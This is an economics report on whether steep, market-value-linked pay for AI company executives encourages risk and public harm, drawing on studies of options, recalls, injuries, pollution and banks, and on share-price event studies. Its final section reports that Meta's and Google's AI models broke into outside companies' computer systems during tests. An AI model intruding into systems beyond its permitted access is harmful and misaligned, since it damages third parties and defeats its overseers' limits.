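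A market-value target is more like heavy company debt than a bonus for each release. James Brander and Tracy Lewis showed in 1986 that a company with large debts may expand more aggressively, because its shareholders can lose no more than they invested and so plan mainly for good outcomes. An executive whose award pays out only at a very high market value has a similar reason to plan for success and ignore failure.

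Some evidence from other industries suggests that boards use pay to reduce competition. In 1999 Rajesh Aggarwal and Andrew Samwick found that executives' pay depended more on rival companies' performance in more competitive US industries. They took this as a sign that boards were trying to avoid price wars. A market-value target has a little of the same effect, because the target gets closer when all AI companies' shares rise.

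Competition also affects which awards boards grant. Meridian thought awards like Musk's were unlikely to become common, but suggested that the race to build the best AI model might make them necessary to keep leaders at large technology companies. If one board grants such an award to keep its chief executive, a rival's board may feel it has to match it. The steeper pay can then make the competition more intense.

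### Executives who are not founders

Meta gave its stock options to senior executives but not to its founder, Mark Zuckerberg, so the argument about founders' wealth barely applies to this plan. Three of the executives each received restricted stock units worth about $53 million at the April 2026 share price, and options that could be worth close to $1 billion if Meta's shares rise far enough. They probably also hold shares from earlier years, but even several hundred million dollars' worth would be less than the possible gain.

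Supporters of the control argument can answer that these executives don't have the final say. Zuckerberg owns shares with extra votes and controls a majority of Meta's voting power, so he can overrule or replace any of them. On this account, Meta gave the steep payoff to executives who don't control the company, and Zuckerberg still has a strong reason to protect his existing stake.

But Zuckerberg cannot read every test result, so he depends on his chief technology officer and chief product officer to tell him which faults are serious and how long they would take to fix. If an executive with $1 billion at stake describes a dangerous fault as minor, Zuckerberg may approve a release that he would otherwise have stopped.

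## Do steep payoffs make executives take more risk?

Critics of market-value targets assume that a steep payoff changes how executives behave. Meta's option holders might play down a dangerous fault to protect a possible gain of $1 billion, but only if that assumption is correct. Economists have studied the question since at least the 1980s, mostly using ordinary stock options, which have a steep payoff but no market-value target.

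### Why a larger grant can make an executive cautious

An option is worth more when the share price is likely to move a long way in either direction. Suppose a Northmere executive holds an option to buy a share at $100. If the share price is equally likely to end at $90 or $110, the option pays $0 or $10, an average of $5. If the price is equally likely to end at $60 or $140, the option pays $0 or $40, an average of $20. The share itself is worth $100 on average in both cases.

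An executive paid in options who cared only about his average payout would want the share price to be as volatile as possible. But most people would rather have a certain $10 million than an even chance of $20 million or nothing. The economist Stephen Ross showed in 2004 that options have two opposing effects on such a person. They spare him losses below the exercise price, which encourages risk. But they also make his wealth swing more with the share price, which gives him a reason to keep the price steady. Ross called this second effect the magnification effect.

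Suppose the executive has $10 million in cash as well as his options, and the share price is $100. A careful plan would certainly raise the price to $120. A risky plan would have an equal chance of taking it to $150 or $90, which also averages $120. Assume that doubling his wealth would please him as much as halving it would hurt. He would then value an even chance of ending up with either of two amounts of wealth the same as having the square root of their product for certain.

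| Options held | Wealth under the careful plan | Wealth under the risky plan | What the risky plan is worth to him |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 100,000 | $12 million | $15 million or $10 million | $12.2 million |
| 250,000 | $15 million | $22.5 million or $10 million | $15 million |
| 1 million | $30 million | $60 million or $10 million | $24.5 million |

With 100,000 options, the executive prefers the risky plan. A grant of 1 million options makes him prefer the careful plan, because it now gives him a certain gain of $20 million that he doesn't want to gamble away.

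Carpenter (2000), in *Does Option Compensation Increase Managerial Risk Appetite?*, reached a similar result with a fuller model, in which a manager can keep adjusting the risk of the assets he controls. Giving him more options led him to reduce volatility, and he sometimes took less risk than he would have with his own money. But as the assets lost value, he took more and more risk, with no upper limit. The option therefore ended either far above its exercise price or far below it.

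A large grant makes an executive cautious only if he has a gain to protect, and an award with a distant target may not give him one. Shares he already owns can make him somewhat more cautious. The Northmere executive would choose the careful plan if he held 1 million plain shares instead of the options. But an added award of slightly more than 60,000 shares, released only at a share price of $150, would make him choose the gamble. This gamble costs shareholders nothing on average, and he would need a larger award to accept one that lost them money on average.

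Armstrong and Vashishtha (2012) argue in *Executive Stock Options, Differential Risk-Taking Incentives, and Firm Value* that options encourage executives to take on market-wide risk more than risk specific to their own company, because they can offset market-wide risk in their personal investments, for example by holding fewer other shares. They can't easily protect themselves in this way against a fault in their company's new AI model.

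### What happened when companies changed executives' pay

Companies that pay in options tend to take more risk. In 2006 Jeffrey Coles, Naveen Daniel and Lalitha Naveen published a study of large US companies from 1992 to 2002. When a chief executive's pay gained more from share-price volatility, the company typically spent more on research and less on buildings and equipment. It also borrowed more and concentrated on fewer businesses.

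This doesn't establish that the pay caused the risk. A drug company that needs to do risky research, for example, may offer stock options to attract an executive willing to run it. Coles, Daniel and Naveen tried to account for this by estimating the effect of pay on risk and of risk on pay at the same time. In *CEO Compensation and Corporate Risk*, Gormley, Matsa and Milbourn (2013) objected that this method assumes the riskiness of a company's business environment doesn't affect the projects it chooses, which is hard to believe.

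An earlier study, *Swinging for the Fences* (Sanders and Hambrick, 2007), found that companies whose chief executives held many options invested heavily and had extreme results, with more big losses than big gains. The same doubt applies here, because executives who are already bold may ask for options.

A change in US accounting rules provided a better test. Until December 2005, companies could generally grant options at the current share price without recording any expense. The new rule required them to deduct the options' estimated value from their profits. This made options look more expensive in the accounts but did not change the incentives they gave executives.

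Hayes, Lemmon and Qiu estimated in *Stock Options and Managerial Incentives for Risk Taking* (2012) that options fell by about 17 percentage points as a share of chief executives' pay. Companies that faced the largest accounting charges cut options the most. They relied more on bonuses, restricted stock and long-term awards, so pay still rose with the share price but less steeply. If steep payoffs made executives take more risk, these companies should have become more cautious. The study found little evidence that they did, either in their investment and borrowing or in their overall risk.

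That result counts against the simple claim that steep pay leads to risk, but the test has weaknesses. The rule applied to every company at once, so there was no unaffected group to compare against. Companies had also debated it for years, and more than 100 had started to record the cost of options as early as 2002, according to Gormley and colleagues.

Companies also replaced some options with shares that vest only if the executive meets a performance goal. *How do Quasi-Random Option Grants Affect CEO Risk-Taking?* (Shue and Townsend, 2017) points out that such shares pay nothing below the goal and more above it, much as an option does. By 2008 nearly 40% of equity awards had performance conditions. Executives' pay may therefore have remained steeper than the fall in options suggests.

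Other researchers studied the same rule and reached a different conclusion. In 2010 Sudheer Chava and Amiyatosh Purnanandam found that options did increase risk-taking. Bakke and colleagues (2016), in *The Causal Effect of Option Pay on Corporate Risk*, studied oil and gas producers from 2003 to 2007. These companies can hedge by fixing the price of future output in advance, which protects them if prices fall. After the rule change, companies that had paid their chief executives in options hedged much more than a control group. The effect may have been easier to see because a chief executive can change a hedge far more quickly than a research programme.

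Shue and Townsend studied increases in option grants that came from the timing of multi-year pay plans rather than from a single rule change. They used data from 1992 to 2010 on the chief executives of about 1,500 large US companies. Many boards set option grants for two or more years at a time. Some promised the same dollar value each year, then raised it when the plan ended. Shue and Townsend used the length of each executive's previous plan to predict when the next increase was due. Grants rose by about 15% more in the predicted years than in others, and boards had mostly fixed the timing before they knew what risks the company would face.

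They also compared these plans with plans that promised the same number of options each year. Suppose two executives each receive 28,128 options worth $1 million when the shares trade at $100. If an industry boom that neither executive controls lifts the shares to $120, the one with a fixed-number plan receives another 28,128 options, now worth $1.2 million, while the one with a fixed-value plan receives only 23,440, still worth $1 million.

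Both methods gave similar answers. A 10% increase in the value of new options made the company's shares 2.8% to 4.2% more volatile. At the median company, this would raise annual volatility from 29% to about 30%. When a new plan was due but the executive's grant did not rise, Shue and Townsend found no significant change in volatility. This makes it less likely that something else about those years, such as a product launch, explains the result.

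Almost half of the increase came from extra borrowing. If Northmere's business is worth $100 billion and it has no debt, a 10% fall in the value of the business costs shareholders 10%. If it has $50 billion of debt, the same fall costs them 20%. An executive can therefore make the shares more volatile by borrowing, without changing the company's products. Shue and Townsend found no significant change in investment. Such a change would have been better evidence that companies were choosing riskier projects.

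The effect was three to five times larger when the new options made up a large share of the executive's total options. This fits the view that a new award affects a hired executive more than a founder. The effect appeared about twice as large in finance and high-tech companies, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

In a 2013 draft of the paper, Shue and Townsend reported that options had little effect on later shareholder returns and may have lowered them slightly. If so, shareholders took on more risk without earning higher returns.

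These results disagree partly because the researchers asked different questions. Hayes and colleagues studied a fall in steepness while the link between pay and the share price stayed roughly the same. Shue and Townsend studied larger option grants, which raise both steepness and the link to the share price, so their figure is the net result of the encouragement to gamble and Ross's magnification effect. Their estimates apply to moderate increases in grants, of 10% to 15%. They warn that a very large grant could make a cautious executive take less risk, so scaling up their figures would not reliably predict the effect of a trillion-dollar award. *CEO Compensation Incentives and Playing It Safe*, a later paper on the accounting rule, still describes the evidence on options and risk as mixed.

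### When a company discovers a new danger

Gormley and colleagues looked for a sudden change in companies' risk rather than in executives' pay. Scientists sometimes discover that a chemical causes cancer after companies have already exposed their workers to it. Those companies may then face lawsuits, higher insurance premiums and stricter regulation. Gormley and Matsa had earlier estimated the typical potential liability at around 5% of a company's assets.

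Each board had set its chief executive's pay before anyone knew about the danger, so the discovery could not have influenced it. Gormley and colleagues compared how executives with steeper and flatter pay responded over the next three years. They left out the years after a chief executive was replaced, because the old pay plan would be a poor measure of the new person's incentives.

Share prices became more volatile at the exposed companies. The rise in volatility was about 50% larger where the chief executive's pay was one standard deviation steeper. Executives with flatter pay did more to offset the new risk by reducing debt, building up cash and buying businesses in other industries. They also made larger cuts to research.

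This is stronger evidence than a simple correlation, but boards had not assigned the pay at random. A cautious executive might have chosen flatter pay and would have reacted cautiously under any pay plan. The results held when Gormley and colleagues controlled for stable differences between executives and for their age and time in the job, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

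The Northmere chief executive from the start of this report is in a similar position, because he has just learned that his model is more dangerous than he thought. The study is some reason to expect that steep pay would make him respond less forcefully. But Gormley and colleagues measured how companies protected their finances, and a company can save cash for lawsuits without making its workplace safer.

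In the same study, boards reacted quickly by making new awards less sensitive to the share price and to volatility. But chief executives' total holdings took three to five years to change significantly, because the executives still had their old awards. A ten-year award like Tesla's could slow this change further.

### Awards that depend on reaching a target

Few researchers have tested how awards with share-price targets affect risk-taking. Studies of ordinary options are only a rough guide, because those options lack the sudden jump in pay at a target.

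The evidence on accounting goals is better. In 2017 Benjamin Bennett, Carr Bettis, Radhakrishnan Gopalan and Todd Milbourn reported that many more companies narrowly beat the goals in their executives' pay plans than narrowly missed them. Companies that had just beaten a goal for earnings per share tended to spend less on research. This suggests that some executives cut useful spending to meet their goals.

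An executive can influence a quarter's earnings more easily than a market value averaged over six months. But Tesla's award to Musk also includes profit milestones. If Tesla were slightly short of $50 billion in adjusted profit, Musk could reach that milestone sooner by cutting spending on tests, though no one has shown that he would.

The mega grants that Larcker and colleagues studied are closer in size to the new awards at AI companies, though still much smaller. When companies made these grants, they valued them at between $109 million and $1.09 billion per chief executive, whereas Tesla estimated its 2025 award at $87.8 billion. The study covers 40 grants to 28 chief executives and does not include Musk's 2018 award at Tesla.

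The terms of 25 awards had ended by December 2025. The median payout was $33 million, or 25% of the original estimate, and five of the 16 chief executives received nothing. The average was higher, at 82% of the estimate, because a few payouts far exceeded their estimates. The chief executives of Axon and the drug company Regeneron each received more than three times the original estimate.

Shareholders usually did badly too. During the completed awards, the median company's share price fell by 27.5%, while the S&P 500 rose by a median of 32.9%. The difference between these medians overstates the typical gap because the periods varied. When Larcker and colleagues compared each company with the index over the same period, the median company trailed the index by 35.9 percentage points.

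Shares in Sorrento Therapeutics, Bright Health, Peloton, Freshworks and Intel all fell by more than 60%, while shares in the software company Palantir rose by 1,779% from its listing in 2020 to the end of 2025. A steep payoff might encourage this pattern of a few huge successes and many large failures.

But these companies may have been risky before their boards made the grants. Thirteen of the 28 made the grants around the time they listed on the stock market, when a company's future is especially uncertain. Boards also made most of the awards between 2020 and 2022, when many technology shares rose steeply and then fell sharply. Among the 15 companies with a longer record, the median company trailed the S&P 500 by 33 percentage points in the three years before its grant. Some of these boards may have turned to a mega grant because the company was in trouble.

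The executives were not typical either. Larcker and colleagues ask whether someone who seeks an award of more than $100 million needs encouragement to be aggressive or is already a risk-taker.

The sample also includes awards without steep payoffs, since 12 of the 40 were restricted shares that vested over time with no performance condition. By a rough count from the company results in the study, these 12 include about seven of the 13 awards that went with returns above the S&P 500, and the other 28 include about six. This is weak evidence against steep payoffs, because three of the seven were grants to one person, Sundar Pichai of Alphabet, and boards may have used options and targets at riskier companies. Palantir, the biggest success in the sample, also had two awards that vested over time and had no share-price target.

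The awards still running beat the index by an average of 152 percentage points, but the median award trailed it by 79. Without Palantir's two awards, the average would be about 82 points below the index. An investor who owned shares in every company might accept many failures for one success like Palantir's, but the employees and customers of a failed company don't share in Palantir's gains.

Larcker and colleagues do not claim that the awards caused these results, because nobody knows how the companies would have done without the awards. The completed group also includes companies that failed or dismissed their chief executives, because either event ends an award early. A low payout can mean that the award protected shareholders from paying for failure, or that it encouraged the risks that led to failure.

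### Financial risk and outside harm

The best of these studies suggest that giving executives more stock options usually leads them to take somewhat more financial risk, at least when the change in pay is moderate. But the researchers measured risk to companies and their shareholders, which can differ greatly from danger to the public. A 30% jump in share price after a successful launch counts as much towards volatility as a 30% drop after an accident. Harm that nobody traces to the company may not affect its share price at all.

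Financial caution can even work against safety. In the carcinogen study, executives with flatter pay made deeper cuts to research. A Northmere executive who wanted to protect the company's finances might likewise cut safety research along with other spending. An executive with a steep payoff, meanwhile, might borrow heavily to buy chips and still test every model properly. To find out whether steep payoffs endanger the public, researchers have to look directly at injuries, product recalls and other harm.

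## Does stock-based pay lead to more harm to the public?

Product recalls, workplace injuries and pollution are common enough that researchers can compare their rates at companies that pay executives differently. Several studies find more harm at companies where the chief executive's pay rises more steeply with the stock price, but few show that the pay caused the harm, and none examines pay tied to a market-value target.

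### Product recalls

In *Throwing caution to the wind*, Wowak, Mannor and Wowak (2015) studied the relationship between chief executives' stock options and recalls of unsafe products. According to Public Citizen, a consumer group, their sample came from two industries that the US Food and Drug Administration regulates closely, and every company had sales and assets of at least $10 million. For each company, they averaged over two years the share of the chief executive's pay that came from options, then looked for recalls in the following year.

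Companies that relied more on options were more likely to have a recall, and had more of them. An increase in options from 25% to 75% of pay was associated with a 35% higher probability of a recall, according to a press report quoted in Strategic CSR's *Stock options* (2016). A relative increase of that size would raise a 10% annual chance of a recall to 13.5%.

Because the pay came before the recalls, the recalls are less likely to have influenced the pay. But a company that launches many new products may have more recalls and also attract bold executives who want options. Recalls are also an imperfect measure of harm, because recalling a faulty product protects customers from further injury, and a more careless company may keep selling a product with the same fault.

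Wowak and colleagues found that the link between options and recalls was weaker when the chief executive was a founder or had served longer. This fits the argument that a new award matters less to someone who already has a large stake. A founder may also care more about the company's reputation. The weaker link doesn't mean that founders have fewer recalls, since a reckless founder could have many regardless of how the board pays him.

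The recall study did not cover restricted stock, which Adam Wowak thought might make executives more careful because they lose money when a risk goes wrong. Musk's Tesla award is an exception because it pays out like an option. Meta's options are closer to the pay in the recall study.

### Injuries and violations at work

In *CEO Risk Taking Equity Incentives and Workplace Misconduct*, Chircop, Tarsalewska and Trzeciakiewicz (2024) counted official penalties above $5,000 for breaking workplace law at 1,916 US companies from 2000 to 2018. These included penalties for unpaid wages and discrimination as well as unsafe conditions. They measured how much each chief executive's holdings gained in value when the share price became more volatile, and mainly compared each company with itself in other years.

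When that gain was one standard deviation larger, companies had 6.7% more violations and 5.5% higher penalties. The average company had 0.406 violations a year, so by this estimate it would have one extra violation about every 37 years, or about 27 a year across 1,000 such companies. The result for penalties was statistically weaker than the one for violations.

Violations had no significant link to how much a chief executive's wealth rose and fell with the share price. This supports critics who worry more about steep payoffs than about stock ownership in general. Chircop and colleagues traced the extra violations to cuts in spending and heavier workloads. They also found that companies with many violations were more profitable, so shareholders may have had little reason to object.

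A test for cause used the US accounting rule that led boards to cut stock options after 2005. It compared the third of companies with the largest option costs to the third with the smallest. Violations fell at the companies the rule affected most, which is better evidence of cause than the comparison over time.

But the rule also led companies to cut options for ordinary staff. *Rank-and-File Employee Stock Options and Workplace Safety* used this cut to show that those options reduce injuries, perhaps because employees stay longer and cooperate more. If so, cutting staff options should have made workplaces more dangerous while flatter executive pay was making them safer. Both findings could be true, since an injury doesn't always lead to a penalty. Still, because the rule changed pay at every level, it is hard to isolate the effect of the chief executive's options.

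The study's measure of steepness leaves out shares that vest only when an executive meets a performance goal, so it doesn't cover awards like Tesla's. The study also excludes mining and construction, where accidents tend to be more severe. Chircop and colleagues describe earlier research on pay and irresponsible conduct as mixed. For example, a 2018 study by Bouslah and colleagues found a link between steep pay and irresponsible conduct before 2007 but none afterwards.

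#### Pressure to meet a number

Executives may also neglect safety because investors expect a certain profit. Caskey and Ozel's *Earnings expectations and employee safety* (2017) compared companies that met or just beat analysts' earnings forecasts with companies that missed or comfortably beat them. The sample covered 868 companies and 35,350 establishment-years (one workplace observed for one year), according to MEC&F Expert Engineers' *Workplace Injuries Are More Common When Companies Face Earnings Pressure* (2017), a reprint of the researchers' summary.

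OHS Insider reported that about one worker in 24 was injured at the companies that met or just beat the forecast, compared with one in 27 at the others. For a company with 10,000 workers, that is about 46 more injuries a year. The difference was 5% to 15% after the researchers accounted for other factors.

Companies that missed their forecasts and companies that comfortably beat them both had fewer injuries, so neither poor business conditions nor strong growth alone would easily explain this pattern. Caskey and Ozel linked the higher injury rates to heavier workloads and unusual cuts in discretionary spending, which includes safety training. They did not randomly assign companies to face pressure to meet forecasts, so they cannot rule out every other cause.

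Their study tests the effect of stock-market pressure, not of pay plans. Missing an earnings forecast can be expensive even if no executive's award depends on it. *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (2017), another summary of the study, published on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, cites eBay, whose share price fell 22% after it missed a forecast by one penny. A market-value target could create similar pressure when a company is close to reaching it, though Tesla's profit milestones are a closer match because earnings forecasts also measure profit.

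Attention from investors can also protect workers. *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* found fewer injuries at companies followed by more analysts. Managers at these companies were also more likely to discuss safety when presenting results. Analysts may therefore make a poor safety record harder to hide, even if they also make executives anxious about profits.

#### Executives with more to lose, or more power

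*CEO Inside Debt and Employee Workplace Safety* (2022) studied "inside debt", the pensions and deferred pay that a company owes its chief executive. Chief executives may lose much of this money if the company goes bankrupt, but they usually gain nothing extra if the share price doubles. Companies whose chief executives held more inside debt had fewer workplace injuries. The link was stronger where injury claims had a larger effect on the company's insurance premiums, as one would expect if executives protect workers partly because injuries cost the company money.

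*Ruthless Exploiters or Ethical Guardians of the Workforce?* covered 31,924 establishment-years from 2002 to 2011. It found that employees at companies with structurally powerful chief executives had fewer injuries and illnesses and took fewer days off because of them. Structural power is authority that comes from a formal position, such as also chairing the board. The paper suggests that chief executives benefit personally from a good safety record, and that power lets them spend money on safety.

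This somewhat supports the idea that a founder in full control can resist pressure to cut corners. But many structurally powerful executives are not founders, and few have anything like Musk's control of SpaceX. The results are also only associations, so safer companies may be more willing to give their leaders power.

### Pollution

In *Executive Compensation and Misconduct*, Minor (2016) examined breaches of environmental law at about 1,500 of the largest US public companies from 1996 to 2006. For each chief executive, he divided the value of options by the combined value of options and stock, so a score of zero meant that all the equity pay was stock and a score of one meant that it was all options.

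Moving from all stock to all options, a much bigger change than most boards would make, was associated with 42% to 65% higher odds that the company broke environmental law. For a company with a 10% chance of a violation, that would raise the chance to between 13.6% and 15.5%. Government fines, which Minor used to measure the severity of the harm, nearly doubled. He also reports some evidence that the incentives themselves were partly responsible, not just the kind of executive who chooses options.

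A spill from BP's pipelines at Prudhoe Bay in Alaska shows why executives might accept such risks. Prosecutors estimated that poor safety standards had saved BP about $9.6 million. The government fine was $20 million, and the total bill came to at least $605 million. If BP had expected to pay only the fine, the savings would have been worth the risk as long as the chance of a spill was below 48%, but the threshold drops to 1.6% if it had expected to pay the whole bill. An executive paid only in options might accept an even higher chance of a spill.

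A company can also pollute for its shareholders' benefit without any unusual pay plan. DuPont released PFOA, a toxic chemical, for six decades. Shapira and Zingales (2026) use the case in *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?* to study how lawsuits, regulators and fear of a bad reputation can all fail at once. In an earlier version, they used internal documents to rule out ignorance and bad governance as explanations. The pollution eventually cost DuPont around $1 billion, but it had looked profitable when the company chose it, given the chance of detection. Paying DuPont's executives in more plain stock would therefore not have given them a reason to stop.

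Environmental rules can also affect pay, which makes Minor's results harder to interpret. *CEO Compensation and Cash-Flow Shocks* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2024) describes a study of more than 2,700 US companies from 1993 to 2019. When stricter environmental rules reduced companies' cash flow, boards made chief executives' pay less steep. Strict rules could therefore lead to both flatter pay and less pollution, even if the pay had no effect on pollution.

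### Bank executives and the 2008 financial crisis

Banks offer a test of what happens when executives own a lot of stock and the danger is a rare collapse. *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis* (Fahlenbrach and Stulz, 2010) compared chief executives' stock holdings at 95 US banks at the end of 2006 with each bank's share price performance from July 2007 to December 2008.

Fahlenbrach and Stulz found that banks did worse when their chief executives had more money at stake, measured by how many dollars the chief executive gained when the share price rose 1%. When this stake was one standard deviation larger, the bank's share-price return was 9.6 percentage points lower and its return on equity was 10.5 points lower. The percentage of the bank that its chief executive owned had no significant link to its share-price return. Neither stock options nor large cash bonuses predicted worse returns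 once they accounted for other differences between the banks.

The chief executives lost an average of $31.5 million on their shares between the end of 2006 and the end of 2008, with a median loss of $5.1 million. More than three-quarters reported no share sales in that period, and Fahlenbrach and Stulz found no sign that any had bought protection against a fall in the share price. They concluded that the executives had not seen the crisis coming and had taken risks they thought would benefit shareholders.

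Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers both collapsed in 2008, and shareholders who had held on since 2000 lost most of their investment. In *The Wages of Failure*, Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann (2010) objected to judging executives' incentives only by what they lost in the collapse. They added up what each bank's top five executives received from 2000 to 2008, apart from salaries. The table gives the figures in January 2009 dollars.

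| Top five executives, 2000–2008 | Bear Stearns | Lehman Brothers |
|---|---:|---:|
| Cash bonuses | $327 million | $164 million |
| Sales of shares and options | $1,106 million | $850 million |
| Stock left after the collapse | $29 million | $0 |
| Total | $1,462 million | $1,014 million |
| Value of holdings at the start | $798 million | $601 million |
| Net gain | $664 million | $413 million |

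The chief executives of Lehman and Bear Stearns each lost more than $900 million from the peak value of shares they still held. By these estimates, Lehman's chief executive still ended the nine years about $222 million ahead. Bear Stearns' chief executive gained only about $28 million, so the argument is much weaker for him than for the rest of his team.

Both banks generally made executives wait five years before selling stock awards. The executives still cashed out regularly, because they had served long enough that an old award became available each year. Meta's executives can also cash out regularly through their quarterly stock units, but Musk cannot do so with his Tesla award before 2033.

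In 2000, Lehman also granted some options that would normally have become exercisable after four and a half years. A third became exercisable early each time the share price stayed at or above one of three targets ($42.50, $47.50 and $52.50) for 15 out of 20 trading days. Lehman met all three targets that year. Meta's 2026 options have a similar feature.

The two groups of researchers agree that the executives did not expect the collapse, since they would otherwise have sold everything they could. Executives can lose fortunes in a collapse and still come out ahead over their whole time in charge, so heavy losses don't prove that their pay encouraged caution. But the dispute doesn't settle whether pay caused the risks. Bebchuk and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence shows only that the executives had an incentive to take too much risk, not that the executives acted on it. They also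 chose two banks already known to have failed, while Fahlenbrach and Stulz compared banks that did well with banks that did badly.

Other research on banks is divided too. In 2013 DeYoung and colleagues found that banks took more risk when their chief executives had stronger incentives to do so. Fahlenbrach and Stulz cite a 2007 study by Mehran and Rosenberg, which found that banks that granted more options held riskier assets but also borrowed less.

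The most worrying result for safety is that banks whose executives held larger stakes did no better. Bank shareholders can gain from risks whose worst losses fall on others, because the government insures deposits and may rescue a failing bank. An executive whose wealth rises and falls with the shareholders' has reason to take those risks. This could explain the result across the 95 banks, although the study measured returns to shareholders, not the harm to taxpayers or people who lost their jobs.

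### How far the results apply to AI companies

The evidence applies best to hired executives with stock options, such as those at Meta. The recall, workplace and pollution studies all suggest that companies do somewhat more harm when these executives' pay rises more steeply with the share price. But the studies cover ordinary companies and option grants, and the effects may be a different size for an award that could pay an executive $1 billion.

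These studies would be very hard to repeat for serious AI accidents. Suppose a developer with flat pay has a 1% chance of a serious accident each year, and steep pay raises that chance by 35%, the increase in the recall study, to 1.35%. Researchers would need about 15,000 company-years of data for each kind of pay to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference by the usual statistical standard. With five developers in each group, collecting that data would take 3,000 years.

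An effect too small to detect could still matter a lot. If an accident did $20 trillion of damage, as in the earlier example, raising a company's yearly chance of one from 1% to 1.35% would add $70 billion a year to the expected harm from that company. Neither percentage is an estimate of the real danger from AI.

Researchers could study smaller AI failures, which are more common, but these may be a poor guide to disasters. In 2005 an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 workers. An independent panel led by former US secretary of state James Baker found that BP had mistaken a falling rate of personal injuries for evidence that the refinery's processes were safe. Preventing an explosion requires different work from preventing falls and cuts. An AI company could similarly reduce everyday errors in its products while neglecting a rare fault that could cause far more harm.

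Workplace inspectors and environmental agencies also gave researchers a fairly consistent record of violations. Most governments do not inspect AI models in a comparable way, and some harm from AI may never be traced to a developer. AI executives may therefore have less to fear from causing harm than the executives in these studies did, and researchers may find that harm harder to detect.

Founders are the hardest group to judge. The recall study suggests that a new award would change a founder's behaviour less than a hired executive's, and the study of powerful chief executives is mildly reassuring about founders' control of their companies. But many of the bank executives also had large fortunes at stake, and those with the most to lose ran banks that did worse. An existing stake is therefore weak evidence that a founder like Musk would be cautious about a rare disaster, especially one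 that would mainly harm other people.

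## How AI companies' market values and conduct have responded to safety failures

A pay plan tied to market value gives an executive a financial reason to prevent safety failures only if those failures lower the company's value. In the summer of 2026, several developers disclosed that their AI models had broken into other companies' computer systems during tests. Two of those developers, Meta and Google's parent Alphabet, are publicly traded, so the disclosures are a chance to see how investors respond.

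### Measuring a share-price reaction

Meta's case became public on Wednesday 5 August. Griffin and Metz reported in *Meta AI model accessed internet, hacked outside firm during testing* that the company's Muse Spark 1.1 model had broken into the systems of an unnamed outside service. The model should have had no internet access, but Irregular, the company running the test, had set it up incorrectly.

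Meta's shares barely moved. They traded at $588.26 before the market opened on Thursday, down 0.09%, according to *Meta-Aktie stabil*, a report from the news agency dpa-AFX. *Meta Platforms (ex Facebook) Aktie News* (2026), from finanzen.ch, shows them up 0.4% at $592.10 the next day. These figures imply that Meta closed on Thursday at about $589.70, up 0.2%.

That figure includes whatever moved the whole market that day. Economists remove the market's part with an event study, which has three steps:

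1. Use a period before the event to estimate how strongly the share usually responds to the market.
2. Multiply that sensitivity by the market's movement on the day of the event. This gives the return the share would normally have had.
3. Subtract the normal return from the actual one. Economists call the difference the abnormal return.

The S&P 500 fell 0.2% on August 6, 2026, according to La Nación's *How major US stock indexes fared Thursday 8/6/2026* (2026). If Meta's shares usually move 1.2 times as much as the index, they should have fallen about 0.2%. They rose 0.2%, so the abnormal return was about +0.4%, or about $6 billion for a company worth roughly $1.5 trillion.

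Meta's shares often move by more than 0.4% for unrelated reasons, so a gain of that size doesn't show that the break-in made the company more valuable. The shares were up 1.5% during trading on 11 August, finanzen.ch reported, and down 1.9% the next day. If a typical daily movement is about 2%, the 95% margin of error on a single day's result is about 4 percentage points either way, and the true effect of the news could have been anything from a loss of a little over $50 billion to a gain of about $65 billion.

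Averaging over many events reduces this noise, but researchers would need about 125 similar events to have an 80% chance of detecting an average fall of 0.5%. They would also need to know when investors learned of each one. The Information published the Meta story earlier on Wednesday, so investors may have reacted before the close that day, and the calculation above would not include that reaction.

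The muted response could also have causes other than indifference to safety. Nobody reported any damage, and Meta could blame the testing company. CBS News' *Meta says its AI model breached a third-party company during testing* noted that this was the third such disclosure in recent weeks, so investors may already have expected more. Some may even have taken the break-in as a sign that Meta's model was good at hacking, a skill security companies pay for.

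The episode cost Meta's executives little relative to the size of their stock awards. The three who received 79,324 restricted stock units each would lose about $470,000 apiece on them if the share price fell by 1%. Their options were already far from worth exercising. At $589.70, the shares would have to rise 89% to reach the lowest exercise price, compared with 66% in April. Most of that increase had other causes, since Meta's shares had fallen to $524.88 on 30 July, according to Trading Economics' *Meta Stock Price Hits 6-week High* (2026), and had recovered to $612.83 by 3 September.

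The evidence on Google is weaker. On Friday 18 September the company confirmed that its Gemini model had broken into three companies' systems during a test in May. Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL's Gemini Breached Three Real Companies During Cybersecurity Test, Says Report* reported that Alphabet's shares were up 0.25% in after-hours trading that evening. Holloway (2026) concluded in *Google's Gemini AI Hack Leaves GOOG Shares Unmoved* that the shares had not reacted, but he wrote on Saturday, before the market had reopened. *Alphabet profitiert trotz KI-Sicherheitsdebatte* (2026) described the shares as rising despite the disclosure. However, Google also faced a privacy fine at the time, and the rise is hard to interpret without comparing it with the wider market's movement.

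Investors do respond quickly to other AI news. SpaceX's shares sank on 5 August after the company increased its AI spending, according to La Nación's *How major US stock indexes fared Wednesday 8/5/2026* (2026). The Business Times' *US stocks fall as investors eye Middle East talks, earnings* reported that the shares rose 6.1% the next day as early investors became free to sell, which many people had expected to push the price down. If SpaceX had made a safety disclosure on either day, its effect on the share price would have been almost impossible to isolate.

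### Tesla's recalls and a jury verdict

The test break-ins caused no known injuries, but people have died in crashes involving Tesla's driver-assistance software. Three events show how Tesla's shares have responded to official findings about it.

In February 2023, Tesla recalled about 363,000 cars because its Full Self-Driving software could break traffic laws at junctions. That December, it recalled about 2 million cars because regulators thought Autopilot did too little to keep drivers attentive. On 1 August 2025, a Florida jury held Tesla one-third responsible for a 2019 crash that killed a young woman, and ordered the company to pay about $243 million.

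The table applies the event-study method to closing prices. It assumes that Tesla's shares usually move twice as much as the S&P 500.

| Event | Tesla | S&P 500 | Normal return for Tesla | Abnormal return |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Recall, 16 February 2023 | −5.7% | −1.4% | −2.8% | −2.9% |
| Recall, 13 December 2023 | +1.0% | +1.4% | +2.7% | −1.8% |
| Verdict, 1 August 2025 | −1.8% | −1.6% | −3.2% | +1.4% |

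The average abnormal return is −1.1%. Tesla's shares commonly move by 3% or 4% a day, so the margin of error is about 4 percentage points either way. The figures are consistent with both no effect and a loss of tens of billions of dollars per event.

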